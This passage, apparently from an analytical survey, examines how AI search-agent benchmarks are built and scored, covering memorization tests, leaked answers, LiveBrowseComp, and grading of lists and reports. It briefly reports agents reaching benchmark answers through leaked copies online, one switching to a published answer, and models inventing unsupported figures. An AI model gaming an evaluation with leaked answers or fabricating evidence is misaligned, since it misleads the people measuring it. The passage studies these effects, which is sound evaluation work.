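The most direct check is to test models closed-book, without search. *LiveBrowseComp* reports such a test of six recent models on BrowseComp, BrowseComp-ZH, GAIA and Humanity's Last Exam (HLE), a set of 2,500 difficult academic questions. Across the 24 combinations of model and benchmark, pass@4 averaged 38.9% and ranged from 20.4% to 62.0%, which Kimi K2.6 reached on BrowseComp-ZH. The highest score on BrowseComp was 44.5%, from MiniMax M2.5.

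These figures are generous because a model with four candidate answers can give a different one on each of its four attempts. Correct answers can also come from inference or guessing rather than memory. The answers in *EvoBrowseComp* depend on facts from 2026, yet DeepSeek-V3.2, a model from 2025, answered 6.3% of the English questions and 10.3% of the Chinese ones without tools. It presumably inferred or guessed them, unless some of the facts were older than they seemed. It may also have had an advantage because it wrote the questions.

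Closed-book scores vary widely between models. In *DeepStress* (2026), GPT-5 mini answered 2% of the questions in BrowseComp-Plus, a version of BrowseComp with a fixed document collection, and the smaller GPT-5 nano answered none. Both answered more than half of the questions in HotpotQA, an older benchmark. According to *Section 6*, Anthropic's summary of the model's capability results, the much stronger Claude Mythos Preview scored 24.0% on BrowseComp without tools or step-by-step reasoning, and 86.9% with tools. The closed-book score was 15.1% for short transcripts, which leave a model little room to work through the clues. Anthropic takes these scores as a sign of limited contamination in training.

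A closed-book score cannot distinguish broad knowledge from memorized answers, because both raise it. *REDSearcher* (2026) describes a search agent that did well with tools but scored lowest of the systems compared when none had them. The paper notes that the other systems' higher scores without tools could reflect broader training, overlap with the benchmarks, or both. Researchers could test for memorization by writing new questions about old facts in the benchmark's style. A model relying on broad knowledge should do equally well on the new and published questions, so a lower score on the new ones would suggest that it had memorized answers.

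A closed-book score also overstates what memory adds, since an agent could have found some of the remembered answers by searching. The formula used earlier for SimpleQA, m + (1 − m)r, gives a rough correction, where m is the closed-book score and r is the share of the remaining answers that the agent finds by searching. On BrowseComp, MiniMax M2.5 scored 44.5% without tools and 73.0% with them, so r is about 51%. DeepSeek V4 Pro went from 20.4% to 69.8%, so r is about 62%. If search would have worked equally well on the remembered questions, memory added about 22 points to MiniMax's score and 8 to DeepSeek's. DeepSeek may therefore be the better searcher despite its lower total score. Memory probably added less than these estimates, because facts that models remember also tend to be easier to find.

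### Searching with the evidence removed

The second experiment in *LiveBrowseComp* tested what agents do when a search cannot succeed. The researchers used the document labels in BrowseComp-Plus to remove every document that supported a correct answer from its collection. They left in the irrelevant documents and the "hard negatives", which look relevant but do not help. The agents could search as usual and again had four attempts per question.

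| Model | Closed-book | Search with the evidence removed |
|---|---|---|
| MiniMax M2.5 | 44.5% | 8.0% |
| Kimi K2.6 | 25.5% | 2.3% |
| GLM 5.1 | 23.3% | 9.4% |
| DeepSeek V4 Pro | 22.5% | 7.0% |
| GLM 5.0 | 21.3% | 7.4% |
| Kimi K2.5 | 19.7% | 2.8% |
| Average | 26.1% | 6.2% |

All six agents did much worse with search than without it, whereas an agent that ignored the useless results and answered from memory would have kept its closed-book score. It is uncertain which benchmark the closed-book scores come from, because the paper labels such scores as BrowseComp in one place and BrowseComp-Plus in another, but the drops are so large that this does not affect the direction of the result.

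The researchers call the underlying problem intrinsic knowledge dependence. In their account, agents guess the answer from memory and search mainly to confirm it, so they fail when no confirmation is available.

The hard negatives may instead have misled the agents, which would explain the numbers at least as well. An agent searching only to confirm its guess would have little reason to abandon it, yet these agents often abandoned correct answers, which suggests that they gave the retrieved documents too much weight. The paper says that search can pull agents away from correct answers toward hard negatives, but still treats the result as evidence that the agents were confirming their guesses.

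Doubting an unsupported guess is also reasonable. Suppose a guess has a 26% chance of being right, and a normal search would find support for a correct guess 80% of the time and never for a wrong one. If the search finds no support, the guess's chance of being right falls to 0.26 × 0.2 / (0.26 × 0.2 + 0.74), or about 7%. An agent that did not know about the missing documents would be right to look for other candidates. But if it found none, it should still have submitted the guess, because BrowseComp does not penalize wrong answers.

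The prompts may have discouraged guessing. Only the closed-book prompt told models to make their best guess when unsure. The standard search prompt told them to cross-check sources and avoid unsupported speculation, and agents that ran out of steps had to answer from the information they had gathered. Epoch AI found on SimpleQA Verified that an instruction to guess can dramatically change a model's willingness to answer, so part of the drop may come from the prompts' wording.

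A follow-up could separate these explanations by giving both groups the same instruction to guess and adding a condition in which every search returns nothing. If scores recovered without the hard negatives, distraction would be the main cause. If they stayed near 6%, the agents would be discarding good guesses because they could not confirm them. Counting how many wrong answers came from hard negatives would also help.

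### Where the queries come from

In the third experiment, the researchers checked whether the key information in each search query on BrowseComp-Plus had first appeared in a retrieved document or in the model's own reasoning. For every model, more than half of the queries came from the model's reasoning, and the share exceeded 60% in later rounds. After failed searches, agents often just reworded the previous query.

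The agents also made little use of the good evidence they found. After a search returned a document that supported the answer, information from that document appeared in the agent's reasoning or final answer within the next three rounds only 25% to 32% of the time, depending on the model.

These results show that the models' own ideas guide much of the search, but that is not necessarily a fault. An inverted question contains nothing obvious to look up, so a person would also think of candidates and check them. Some queries counted as the model's own may also build on what it has read. For example, an agent that learns a company was founded in 1987 might search for its thirtieth anniversary in 2017, even though no page it read mentioned that year. The low use of evidence looks more like a weakness, although some documents may have repeated what the agent had already established.

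Guessing before searching would matter more if agents succeeded mainly when their first guess was right. The number of searches per question offers some evidence that they did. On BrowseComp, agents finished a distinct cluster of questions after very few searches, which would make sense if they already suspected the answer. This cluster largely disappeared on the researchers' new benchmark, which asks about recent facts.

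### LiveBrowseComp: questions about the previous 90 days

Each of LiveBrowseComp's 335 questions depends on at least one fact published in the 90 days before the researchers built the set. They started from six continuously updated databases covering world news, films and television, video games, software vulnerabilities, sports and earthquakes.

Information about famous events can reach a model soon after they happen, because developers continue to update models after the main training run. The researchers therefore tried to select obscure events, using a separate scoring rule for each database. For news, a language model rated each article on the breadth of its audience, the fame of the people involved and the event's impact on society. The researchers kept articles with middling scores, because most lower-scoring articles were spam and the higher-scoring ones were global headlines. This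 reduced 459,000 articles to about 1,000.

Films earned points for having few votes, low popularity and no box-office revenue. They still needed a plot summary, at least three cast members and an identifier from IMDb or Wikidata, so a solver would have something to find.

The rules for sports and earthquakes put less weight on obscurity. A match earned points for being a final or drawing more than 50,000 spectators, and stronger earthquakes earned more points. These rules favor significant, well-documented events, so not all questions start from something obscure. Another filter removed facts that might still change, such as a film's total revenue.

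Annotators then researched each event and wrote a question about it. One question is based on *Where do I go from Here?*, an eight-minute film released in March 2026. It asks for the title of a film about diaspora in which the director plays the lead. The film was made by two production companies, one of which is named after a 1970s budgeting method that starts each cycle from zero. A question can also have an old answer if finding it requires new information. For example, another question uses a newly disclosed software flaw to identify an older one, and asks for the year of the older flaw, which is 2020.

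Three other people tried to solve each question by searching the web, and the team dropped it if any of them succeeded within 30 minutes. Reviewers also looked for older pages that could replace the recent ones. The team removed a question if every recent page could be replaced, because the question then did not depend on new information. To look for other correct answers, the team ran four AI models eight times each on every question, and reviewers checked the models' answers against the clues.

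### Lower scores and a different order

All the models scored below 2% on LiveBrowseComp without tools and between 28.0% and 43.2% with search. The scores in the table are avg@4, unlike the pass@4 figures above.

| Model | BrowseComp | LiveBrowseComp | Drop in points |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-5.4 | 72.1% | 43.2% | 28.9 |
| Seed 2.0 | 77.3% | 41.5% | 35.8 |
| Claude Sonnet 4.6 | 69.3% | 41.4% | 27.9 |
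| Gemini 3.1 Pro | 67.0% | 40.0% | 27.0 |
| DeepSeek V4 Pro | 61.4% | 38.3% | 23.1 |
| DeepSeek V3.2 | 51.4% | 37.6% | 13.8 |
| GLM 5.1 | 68.0% | 33.9% | 34.1 |
| Kimi K2.6 | 62.4% | 31.7% | 30.7 |
| Kimi K2.5 | 60.6% | 30.5% | 30.1 |
| GLM 5.0 | 59.0% | 28.5% | 30.5 |
| MiniMax M2.5 | 60.4% | 28.0% | 32.4 |

The paper's abstract reports a drop of 25 to 40 points, but the scores in the paper show drops of about 14 to 36 points, with an average of 29.

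To test whether the new questions were simply harder, the researchers asked people who had not written any of them to try questions from both benchmarks. They solved 30% of the BrowseComp questions and 31% of the LiveBrowseComp ones, and took similar amounts of time. This is good evidence against a large difference in difficulty for people, but the precision of the comparison depends on how many questions they tried. With 100 from each benchmark, it could easily miss a 10-point difference.

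Questions that are equally hard for people are not always equally hard for agents, as BLUR's questions about half-remembered things showed. Recent, little-known events may appear on fewer pages, and a search engine may not have indexed all of them. The agents used a single search service, which the paper lists as a limitation. The average drop of 29 points may therefore be due partly to trouble finding new pages, as well as to the loss of useful knowledge.

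The evidence-removal table does not establish that memory accounts for the differences in how much models lost. If memory explained most of the drop, models with higher closed-book scores should have lost more, but the six models show this pattern only weakly. MiniMax M2.5 had twice the closed-book score of GLM 5.0, but its drop was only two points larger. DeepSeek V4 Pro and GLM 5.1 had almost equal closed-book scores, yet GLM 5.1 lost 11 points more. The correlation between closed-book score and drop is about 0.3, which means little with six models. Closed-book scores may also miss some of memory's help, since a model that cannot name the answer may still know enough to search in the right place.

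The ranking also changed less than the paper suggests. Seed 2.0, GPT-5.4 and Claude Sonnet 4.6 took the top three places on both benchmarks. The paper reports a rank correlation of 0.74 between the two benchmarks, compared with 0.87 between BrowseComp and BrowseComp-ZH, and concludes that the older rankings do not reliably carry over to new questions. Much of the change comes from DeepSeek V3.2, which rose from last place to sixth. The rank correlation calculated from the scores in the table is 0.77 with that model and 0.92 without it.

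DeepSeek V3.2's rise may be partly due to a difference in harnesses. The LiveBrowseComp team says it used one harness for all models, but this model's scores on BrowseComp and BrowseComp-ZH, 51.4% and 65.0%, are identical to those that *EvoBrowseComp* took from developers' reports. If the LiveBrowseComp team also copied these scores, they came from a different harness than the model's LiveBrowseComp score, which would partly explain its unusually small drop.

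The two benchmarks of recent facts also rank this model differently. On LiveBrowseComp, DeepSeek V3.2 beat GLM 5 by 9 points. On EvoBrowseComp, GLM 5 led by 16 points in English and tied in Chinese. EvoBrowseComp allowed only 40 tool calls per question, and many attempts by DeepSeek's newer V4 models reached this limit, so the gap in results could again come from different harnesses. Whatever the cause, removing the advantage of memory is not enough to produce a stable ranking of search skill.

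### How long new facts stay new

A 90-day window guarantees that questions are fresh when the benchmark is built, but not afterward. Anthropic trained Claude Opus 4.6 on web pages from up to May 2025 and released it in February 2026, about nine months later. With the same delay, models released from around December 2026 could have facts from March 2026 in their training data. Developers with shorter delays could release such models sooner.

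Models may never retain the most obscure of these facts, which would keep the benchmark useful for longer. But the published questions and answers can also enter training data, and a single copy contains everything a model needs to answer without searching. Repeating the closed-book test with each new generation of models would give some warning. A score well above 2% would mean that some questions no longer require search, though a model could gain useful background knowledge before its closed-book score rose.

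Renewing LiveBrowseComp takes a lot of human work. Writing and checking a question involves at least eight people, including a final reviewer who compares the others' findings. The annotators earned about $9.60 an hour. If three people each spend 30 minutes checking a question's difficulty, that step alone takes about 500 hours and costs about $4,800 for 335 questions. The full cost is much higher because it also includes the research and writing, the other checks, and the questions the team discarded. The paper describes the process as expensive and hard to scale.

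Automating benchmark construction reduces the need for people but can still be expensive. The AI agents that built EvoBrowseComp used about 40,000 hours of GPU time, or 50 for each of the 800 final questions, and made more than 120,000 searches and page visits. *EvoBrowseComp* promises continuous renewal at minimal cost in its introduction, but later cites high cost and a shortage of suitable new facts as reasons to update the set only once a year.

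The automated questions were less reliable too. People checked 400 of them, and 87.8% passed every test. The rest had problems such as incorrect evidence or ambiguous wording. If the same rate holds for the full set, about 98 of the 800 questions have some defect, although not every defect makes the answer wrong.

Closed-book scores on EvoBrowseComp were low but not negligible. Claude Opus 4.8 scored highest, with 9.0% in English and 14.0% in Chinese, compared with 46.2% and 38.3% with tools. At each yearly update, the researchers plan to remove questions that most of the leading models can answer without tools. Questions whose answers only one or two models have learned will remain, giving those models an unfair lead.

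### Answers met online during a test

New questions about recent facts protect a benchmark only until someone posts its answers online, where agents can find them. Han, Mankikar and colleagues (2025), in *Search-Time Data Contamination*, measured how often this happened with three agents from Perplexity, a company that sells AI search. They recorded every source the agents retrieved and flagged web addresses that pointed to copies of the benchmarks on Hugging Face.

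| Benchmark | Share of questions exposed |
|---|---|
| HLE | 3.4% |
| GPQA (graduate-level science) | 1.9–4.2% |
| SimpleQA | 1.0–1.2% |

The study's summary figure of about 3% therefore fits HLE better than SimpleQA. In one recorded case, an agent worked out its own answer, then found the published answer and switched to it.

The exposed questions might have been easier than the rest, so Han and colleagues blocked Hugging Face and reran the same questions. Accuracy fell by about 15%. If that means 15 percentage points, exposure added about half a point to the overall HLE score. The effect on SimpleQA was smaller because fewer questions were exposed and the agents already answered most of them correctly.

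These figures could be too low, since the check looked only for certain addresses on one website. Scores on HLE and SimpleQA fell when the researchers limited searches to pages from before each benchmark's release, which suggests that later pages helped. Some of those pages may have contained copied answers, and others legitimate new information. The rates for Perplexity's agents do not apply to every system, since agents from Anthropic, Google and OpenAI almost never retrieved a Hugging Face page.

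*Search-Time Contamination in Deep Research Agents* (Wang, Zhang and colleagues, 2026) shows that exposure depends on the benchmark and the agent. The study examined six sets of medical questions and distinguished between search results that point to benchmark material, pages that contain the question, and pages that contain both question and answer. The agent Tongyi DeepResearch found published answers to nearly a quarter of the questions in MedMCQA, an older set that exam-preparation sites have copied widely, and to about 1% of those in MedXpertQA, a newer set.

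On MedQA, Tongyi DeepResearch found the published answer to fewer than 3% of the questions, while Google's Gemini Deep Research visited pages containing both the question and the answer for 60 of 100 sampled questions. Because exposure to published answers varies this much between systems, a developer can't correct for it by subtracting the same amount from every score on a benchmark.

Wang and colleagues report that contamination raised scores by up to 4%, based on 149 biology and chemistry questions from HLE. That figure seems to be the difference between the agent's overall score, 24.8%, and its score on questions for which no suspicious web address appeared, 20.8%. The two groups of questions may differ in difficulty, and on two of the larger medical sets the agent did better when no such address appeared. The agent found explicit answers to only three of the 149 questions, so copying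 answers could have added at most two percentage points.

Han and colleagues recommended BrowseComp as a better test of search agents than general knowledge benchmarks, but it later had a similar problem. In March 2026, Anthropic corrected Claude Opus 4.6's scores after an improved check showed that the model had sometimes reached benchmark answers by unintended routes. The company marked three more answers as incorrect, which lowered the model's single-agent score from 83.97% to 83.73%.

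With several agents working together, the new check flagged 11 answers. Anthropic removed the leaks and reran those questions, and the agents still answered eight correctly, so most of the flagged answers did not depend on the leak. The correction lowered the score from 86.81% to 86.57%. Claude Sonnet 4.6's scores fell slightly more, from 74.72% to 74.01% with one agent and from 82.62% to 82.07% with several.

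The corrections cover only cases an earlier check missed, so they do not show how many points leaks would add to an unchecked score. They also depend on a developer's willingness to examine its own records. Han and colleagues recommend blocking known sources, searching the records for copied questions, and publishing both the records and the filters used. It helps less to hide answers behind a login or mark a file with a string so that developers can exclude it from training, because other people have reposted benchmarks without either protection.

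### Comparing the three effects

The available measurements come from different models and tests, so they support only a rough comparison.

| Source of the extra correct answers | Measurement | Size |
|---|---|---|
| Knowledge from training, including any memorized benchmark answers | Estimated addition to two models' pass@4 on BrowseComp | 8 and 22 points |
| Benchmark answers memorized in training | Claude Mythos Preview's closed-book score on BrowseComp, as a rough upper limit | At most 24% of questions |
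| Answers met online | Anthropic's corrections to BrowseComp scores | 0.2–0.7 points |
| Answers met online | Estimated addition to Perplexity agents' scores on HLE | About 0.5 points |

Knowledge from training is probably the largest source of correct BrowseComp answers that did not come from searching. These figures don't show how much of that knowledge is memorized benchmark answers, because the closed-book tests count memorized answers and other knowledge together. Benchmark answers that models find online add much less when developers check for them, but the medical benchmarks show that exposure can be far greater for widely copied questions.

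The top three systems in OpenAI's September 2026 table are so close that a correction as small as Claude Sonnet 4.6's could change their order. A difference in what the models remember could also change it, even if every developer blocked every leak.

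## Asking for complete lists, tables and reports

An agent that needs one answer can stop as soon as it finds a name that fits every clue, but an agent that needs every answer has no similar way to know when to stop, because finding ten correct names does not show that there is no eleventh. It can check each name as it would check a BrowseComp answer, but often no single page confirms that the list is complete. Gupta and colleagues, who built DeepSearchQA, describe the skill required as telling "I have not found it yet" apart from "It does not exist."

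From 2025 on, several benchmark builders asked models for lists, tables or whole reports, partly to make the tasks harder and partly to make them more like real research. They then had to decide how much credit to give a partly correct answer, and that decision can make the same performance look excellent or terrible.

### Partial credit and all-or-nothing scoring

*DeepSearchQA search results on OpenRouter* (OpenRouter, 2026) gives an example from tests by OpenRouter, a service that gives developers access to many companies' models. The agent had to list the universities that were in the top 20 of the QS world rankings for 2021 and also in two narrower QS top tens. The reference answer lists Columbia, Harvard, Princeton, Stanford and Yale, but the agent found only Harvard and Yale.

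Precision is the share of the submitted items that are correct, here 2 of 2, or 100%. Recall is the share of the reference items that the agent found, here 2 of 5, or 40%. F1 is the harmonic mean of the two:

F1 = 2 × precision × recall / (precision + recall) = 2 × correct / (submitted + reference).

This gives 4/7, or 57%. If the agent had instead listed all five universities and three wrong ones, its precision would have been 62.5%, its recall 100% and its F1 77%. Under all-or-nothing scoring, both answers get zero.

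F1 has the same form as SimpleQA's F-score and rewards guessing in the same way. An agent whose list would score 80% raises its expected score by adding any name with more than a 40% chance of being correct. Under all-or-nothing scoring, it should leave out a name with a 45% chance, because the list is more likely to be perfect without that name.

All-or-nothing scoring makes long answers look very hard. If each of 20 entries has a 95% chance of being right, independently of the others, the average entry score is 95%, but the whole list is right only 36% of the time. The same arithmetic applies to GAIA's chains of steps.

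| Accuracy per entry | Perfect lists of 20 | Perfect lists of 100 | Perfect lists of 1,000 |
|---|---|---|---|
| 95% | 36% | 0.6% | Near 0 |
| 99% | 82% | 37% | Near 0 |
| 99.9% | 98% | 90% | 37% |

A system with 95% accuracy per entry and one with 99% differ by 4 points in average entry score and by 46 points in the share of 20-entry lists they get entirely right. The two gaps are about equally informative. On a benchmark of 200 such lists, each is about 10.5 times its standard error, because all-or-nothing scoring increases the noise in about the same proportion as the difference. With 1,000 entries per list, neither system would get any list entirely right, so all-or-nothing scoring would show no difference between them, while the average entry score would still separate them easily.

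The highest attainable score also depends on the scoring rule. If 1% of the entries in the answer keys are wrong, a perfect system still scores 99% when each entry is graded separately, but only about 82% on 20-entry lists when every entry must match.

### DeepSearchQA: chains of filters

DeepSearchQA, which Gupta and colleagues at Google published in January 2026, has 900 prompts in 17 fields. Some ask for one obscure fact, and others ask for a complete set of answers, often found by applying several filters in turn. One prompt starts with the cities where the average house price was under £200,000 in a 2023 index. From these, the solver keeps the five English cities with the most green space, next the three with the highest share of people in work, and then drops any that had introduced a clean air zone before 2024. A solver that misses a city at the first step will not consider it in the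 later ones.

To check the answer key, three reviewers researched each prompt without seeing the writer's answer. The team then resolved disagreements and dropped ambiguous prompts. Every prompt refers to a fixed date or a static source, so the correct list should not change.

The launch results divide the responses into four groups. The paper reports the shares for three of them, and the table's figure for the fourth, responses with items missing, is the remainder.

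| System | Perfect | Some items missing | Complete but padded | Nothing correct | F1 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Gemini Deep Research Agent | 66.1% | 13.7% | 10.3% | 10.0% | 81.9% |
| GPT-5 Pro | 65.2% | 12.6% | 8.1% | 14.1% | 79.0% |
| GPT-5 | 59.4% | 14.1% | 6.6% | 19.9% | 73.2% |
| Gemini 3 Pro Preview | 56.6% | 20.8% | 9.9% | 12.8% | 76.9% |
| Claude 4.5 Haiku | 12.8% | 14.3% | 1.9% | 71.0% | 22.2% |

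GPT-5 produced slightly more perfect answers than Gemini 3 Pro Preview, but its F1 was almost four points lower because it more often found nothing. Which model did better depends on whether a partial list is useful.

The best agents left out correct items more often than they added wrong ones. Wrong additions include near misses, such as Pluto in a list of planets, and a second candidate where only one can be right. The agents sometimes missed items because they stopped searching too early. GPT-5 Pro, for example, found a spreadsheet that seemed to contain all the airport rankings it needed, but gave up when it could not open the file. The Gemini agent could not open it either, but it tried other sources and found part of the answer. Most answers from weaker models contained nothing correct, so those models rarely got far enough to make either mistake.

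Scores have risen since. LLM Stats lists Claude Opus 4.8 first with 0.931, probably its F1, the benchmark's main measure. OpenRouter counts only perfect answers, and its best result in August 2026 was 77.0%, from Claude Opus 5. These figures may describe similar performance, because F1 was 14 to 16 points higher than the share of perfect answers for the two best systems at launch. OpenRouter's agents were also at a disadvantage because they could read only the excerpts in search results, not open the pages.

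In OpenRouter's tests, models produced complete lists much more often when they could search more. Using the same search engine, GPT-5.6 Sol answered 42.7% of the questions perfectly with one search turn, 59.4% with up to five and 73.6% with up to 25. Claude Opus 5 rose from 34.8% to 58.0% and then 77.0%. It trailed Sol with one turn and led with up to 25, though that lead could be due to chance. Several of the other top results come from only 100 questions, where a score of 75% has a margin of error of more than eight points.

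### WideSearch: hundreds of easy facts

*WideSearch* (Wong, Wang et al., 2025) uses tasks that require collecting many facts that are easy to find. In each of its 200 tasks, half in English and half in Chinese, the agent fills in a table with fixed columns. One task requires the date, tour name, country, city and venue of all 533 Taylor Swift concerts from January 2010 to May 2025. The average table has about 940 cells in English and 2,000 in Chinese.

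The tasks began as real user queries, which annotators rewrote to remove ambiguity. The ByteDance team dropped any task that a model could complete from memory, and any that a person finished within 10 minutes or with fewer than 10 web pages. In a sample of the tasks that remained, people took an average of 2 hours and 20 minutes and consulted 44 pages.

| Launch result | Perfect tables | F1 over cells |
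|---|---|---|
| OpenAI o3, as a team of agents | 5.1% | 57.3% |
| Gemini 2.5 Pro, in Google's own product | 4.3% | 59.1% |
| Claude Sonnet 4, as a team of agents | 3.6% | 62.2% |
| One person working alone | 20.0% | 82.4% |

The three AI systems rank in opposite orders in the two columns. With 200 tasks, differences of about a point in perfect tables mean little, so the first column mainly shows that all the systems were bad at producing them. The human figure is also rough, since it represents four perfect tables in 20 tasks.

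If errors were spread evenly, a person with 82% accuracy would almost never fill hundreds of cells without a mistake. Errors must be concentrated in some tables, so the simple formula exaggerates how rare perfect answers are. Perfect tables are still much rarer than correct cells. When the team gave Kimi K2 up to 128 attempts at each task, its best cell-level F1 per task averaged close to 80%, but it produced a perfect table even once on fewer than 20% of the tasks. Wong and colleagues conclude that agents can find the individual facts, and that the main obstacle is collecting all of them without an error.

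Agents left out more than they made up, with recall lower than precision in every part of the test. Often an agent missed items because it didn't break the request into enough separate searches or stopped when the first one returned nothing. Other agents misread a page or filled gaps from memory. Some answers failed for reasons unrelated to research, either because they were not valid tables, which scored zero, or because the model declined to write out so much data.

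A program does most of the grading by matching rows and comparing dates, numbers and names, while a model judges cells whose wording can vary. The model's judgments agreed with those of human experts about 98% of the time. That is accurate enough for the cell-level score but less reassuring for counting perfect tables, because a single misjudged cell can make a correct table count as a failure.

By October 2026, cell-level scores were well above the launch results. *WEB$HELL* (Kim, Kim et al., 2026) tested GPT-5.6 Luna, a cheaper relative of GPT-5.6 Sol, in four harnesses, the software around the model. With only this software changed, the model's F1 ranged from 66.0% to 78.2%, close to the score of a person working alone.

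*DeepWideSearch* (2025) combined this kind of table with the search for hidden facts, and leading agents had an average success rate of only 2.39%. With scores this close to zero, the benchmark is a poor way to tell agents apart until they improve.

### DeepWeb-Bench: figures that no page states

Xie and colleagues built DeepWeb-Bench in May 2026 because, they write, research products already scored strongly on earlier tests, including DeepSearchQA and WideSearch. As evidence, they cite two product announcements from 2025, before DeepSearchQA existed. Later DeepSearchQA scores support the claim for that benchmark, but WideSearch's perfect-table scores at launch don't support it for WideSearch.

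Each of the 100 tasks covers one industry and compares eight companies or other entities on eight questions. One question asks for a published figure, four require a calculation from several figures, and two ask for a projection or the outcome of a hypothetical scenario. The last tests how an agent handles conflicting or missing evidence, and its correct answer may be "not available".

One cell is for the gross profit that the Chinese carmaker BYD earned per vehicle. Calculating it requires the car division's revenue (602 billion yuan), its gross margin (20.2%) and the number of cars delivered (4.27 million), which give about 28,500 yuan. GPT-5.5 found the right figures but applied the margin to the whole company's revenue, 777 billion yuan, and received half credit. This mistake should make its answer about 29% too high, although the paper describes it as 34% too low.

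Another cell is for a figure the company does not disclose. Qwen 3.6 Plus scored zero for giving a precise number from an anonymous blog. Claude Opus 4.7 got full credit for explaining that the figure was not available, and DeepSeek V4 Flash got half credit for a wide estimate with a stated method.

GPT-5.5 scored highest with 33.4%, followed by Claude Opus 4.7 with 31.8%. Five models scored between 26% and 29%, and Kimi K2.6 came last with 16.8%. Even a marginally relevant attempt earns a quarter of a point, so a table full of such attempts would score 25%, close to the nine-model average of 27%. Agents had only 30 minutes to fill 64 cells, and blank cells scored zero, so part of the difficulty may be speed.

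GPT-5.5's 1.5-point lead is not secure. Over 100 tasks, a gap that size is reliable only if the difference between the two models' scores has a standard deviation across tasks of less than about 8 points. GPT-5.5 also graded the answers, and a slight preference for its own could account for a lead this small. Its grades agreed well with human grades on 200 sampled cells (a kappa of 0.82, where 1 is perfect agreement and 0 is chance), but that check measures overall accuracy and could miss such a preference.

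Two annotators sorted 500 failed cells by cause.

| Cause | Four best models | Other five models |
|---|---|---|
| Right inputs, wrong calculation | 31% | 24% |
| Precise number without adequate evidence | 22% | 38% |
| Picked one of several conflicting sources without saying so | 18% | 14% |
| Answered for the wrong scope | 15% | 12% |
| Did not find the source | 14% | 12% |

Xie and colleagues conclude that retrieval is not the bottleneck. The table supports this if retrieval means reaching the right document. But the models averaged only 33% on the cells that required a published figure, so they evidently also struggled to extract the right number from the documents.

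The benchmark was still difficult in October 2026, at least for a cheaper model. GPT-5.6 Luna scored between 26.6% and 31.1% in the four harnesses that Kim and colleagues compared. That 4.5-point spread is almost as large as the gap between first and third place at launch.

### Grading whole reports

Many research requests have no fixed set of correct table entries. A policy brief has to select, explain and weigh evidence, and two good briefs may share few sentences. A language model usually scores such reports against a rubric, a list of criteria.

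DeepResearch Bench, a widely used example, has 100 PhD-level tasks and two scoring methods, according to *How Far Are We from Genuinely Useful Deep Research Agents?* (OPPO AI Agent Team, 2025). RACE rates a report's comprehensiveness, depth, readability and adherence to instructions relative to a reference report that Gemini 2.5 Pro Deep Research wrote. FACT measures how many citations a report contains and how accurate they are.

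The OPPO team rewrote the tasks with more detailed instructions and added 419 checklist items, such as required content. The checklist and RACE ranked the systems differently. Tongyi DeepResearch came last of 13 entries on RACE, with a score of 30.1, but second on the checklist, where it met 67.5% of the requirements. Gemini 2.5 Pro Deep Research came first on RACE and fourth on the checklist. A report can meet most of its explicit requirements and still be shallow, so both rankings may be right, but neither is a general ranking of how well the systems write reports.

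Across about 1,000 reports, the most common fault was invented material that looked professional, such as unsupported methods or references. It accounted for 19% of all failures. Gathering too little outside information came second, at 16%. Single-answer benchmarks would miss the invented material if the final answer was right.

RACE's relative scale compresses differences near the top. Gemini's own score was 51.0, which suggests that a score of about 50 means equal to the reference. If a report's score is its share of the two reports' combined marks, a report that the judge rates 10% better than the reference scores only 52.4. In Kim and colleagues' tests, GPT-5.6 Luna scored between 52.7 and 53.4 in all four harnesses, although the same harnesses had produced a 12-point range on WideSearch. Either better fact-gathering hardly improved the reports, or the judge's scores did not reflect the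 improvement.

*DEER* (Han, Kim and colleagues, 2026) tries to make the judging more dependable. Experts turned 50 questions from Humanity's Last Exam into report assignments and wrote guidance for each on what a good report must contain. A model uses that guidance to score every report from 1 to 10 on the same 101 rubric items.

DEER uses a separate program to check the report's claims against its sources. Many existing checkers look only at sentences with a citation, but a writer often cites a source once and relies on it for several sentences. DEER's program traces the uncited sentences back to the earlier citation. If a report cites a source for a solar cell's efficiency and explains the reason in the next sentence, the program checks both sentences against that source. It cannot check a claim that has no source anywhere, such as one that the panels survive hurricanes.

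The experts' guidance helped the model judges more than the detailed rubric did. The team compared five model judges with human experts on 45 reports. When the judges gave only an overall impression, their average correlation with the experts was 0.63. Adding the 101 items raised this only to 0.64 and made the judges agree less with one another. With the guidance, the correlation rose to 0.73, compared with 0.81 between two human experts. The guidance works somewhat like an answer key, because it lists content that a judge can check for.

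Even then, only about 56% of the variation in a single judge's scores reflected differences between the reports, and the rest came from the judges. Averaging five judges' scores raised the share to 87%, but in the main results a single model, GPT-5.2, judges report quality.

| System | Overall score out of 10 |
|---|---|
| GPT-5.2 with search | 6.62 |
| OpenAI Deep Research | 6.50 |
| Gemini 2.5 Pro Deep Research | 6.42 |
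| Claude Opus 4.5 with search | 6.41 |
| GPT-5.2 without search | 5.89 |

If the judge's random error on one report were typically one point, the gap between two systems' average scores over 50 reports would have an error of about 0.2 points, as large as the spread of the top four. Scoring more reports would reduce this error, but it would not remove any consistent bias the judge has toward certain styles. As with DeepWeb-Bench, the highest-scoring model was also the judge.

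Scoring each criterion separately lets DEER detect effects of search that a short-answer test could not. Search greatly improved the scores for evidence, but for some models it made the writing and analysis worse. Claude Opus 4.5's score for analytical soundness fell from 5.70 to 5.14 with search, while GPT-5.2's hardly changed. Han, Kim and colleagues suggest that a lot of outside material can make the argument less clear.

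### The dispute over realism

Few people look for a television series by describing where its actors were born, as a benchmark puzzle might require. Gupta and colleagues call many existing benchmarks too contrived to represent real needs, and the OPPO team objects that tests with fixed answers don't measure report writing. Developers who optimize for puzzles may improve skills that users rarely need at the expense of more useful ones.

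*DRACO* (2026) instead draws its tasks from tens of millions of requests to Perplexity's research product and uses expert-grounded rubrics for accuracy, completeness, presentation and citations. Perplexity's product scored highest in every domain. It may well be the best, but requests from its own users could favor it, since people are likely to keep using a product for the things it does well. Outsiders would find this possible bias harder to check than a name or a date.

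Defenders of puzzles can cite the measurements above. Judges matched human experts on 98% of WideSearch's cells, while a single judge's scores for DEER's reports were almost half noise. A firm comparison between two similar systems needs grading as reliable as WideSearch's.

WideSearch based its tables on real queries, but its annotators kept only requests with stable, public and indisputable answers. That rule would exclude a request for advice or for a judgment on conflicting studies. DeepWideSearch acknowledges that its questions still differ somewhat from real ones in how a solver reaches the answer.

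The dispute would matter less if puzzle scores predicted how well systems do useful research. A direct test would have people do the same research jobs with different systems and compare the results. So far, most of the evidence comes from comparing benchmarks. Four models have scores on both DeepWeb-Bench, which resembles an analyst's work, and BrowseComp, in runs by the LiveBrowseComp team.

| Model | BrowseComp | DeepWeb-Bench |
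|---|---|---|
| Claude Sonnet 4.6 | 69.3% | 28.0% |
| GLM 5.1 | 68.0% | 28.2% |
| Kimi K2.6 | 62.4% | 16.8% |
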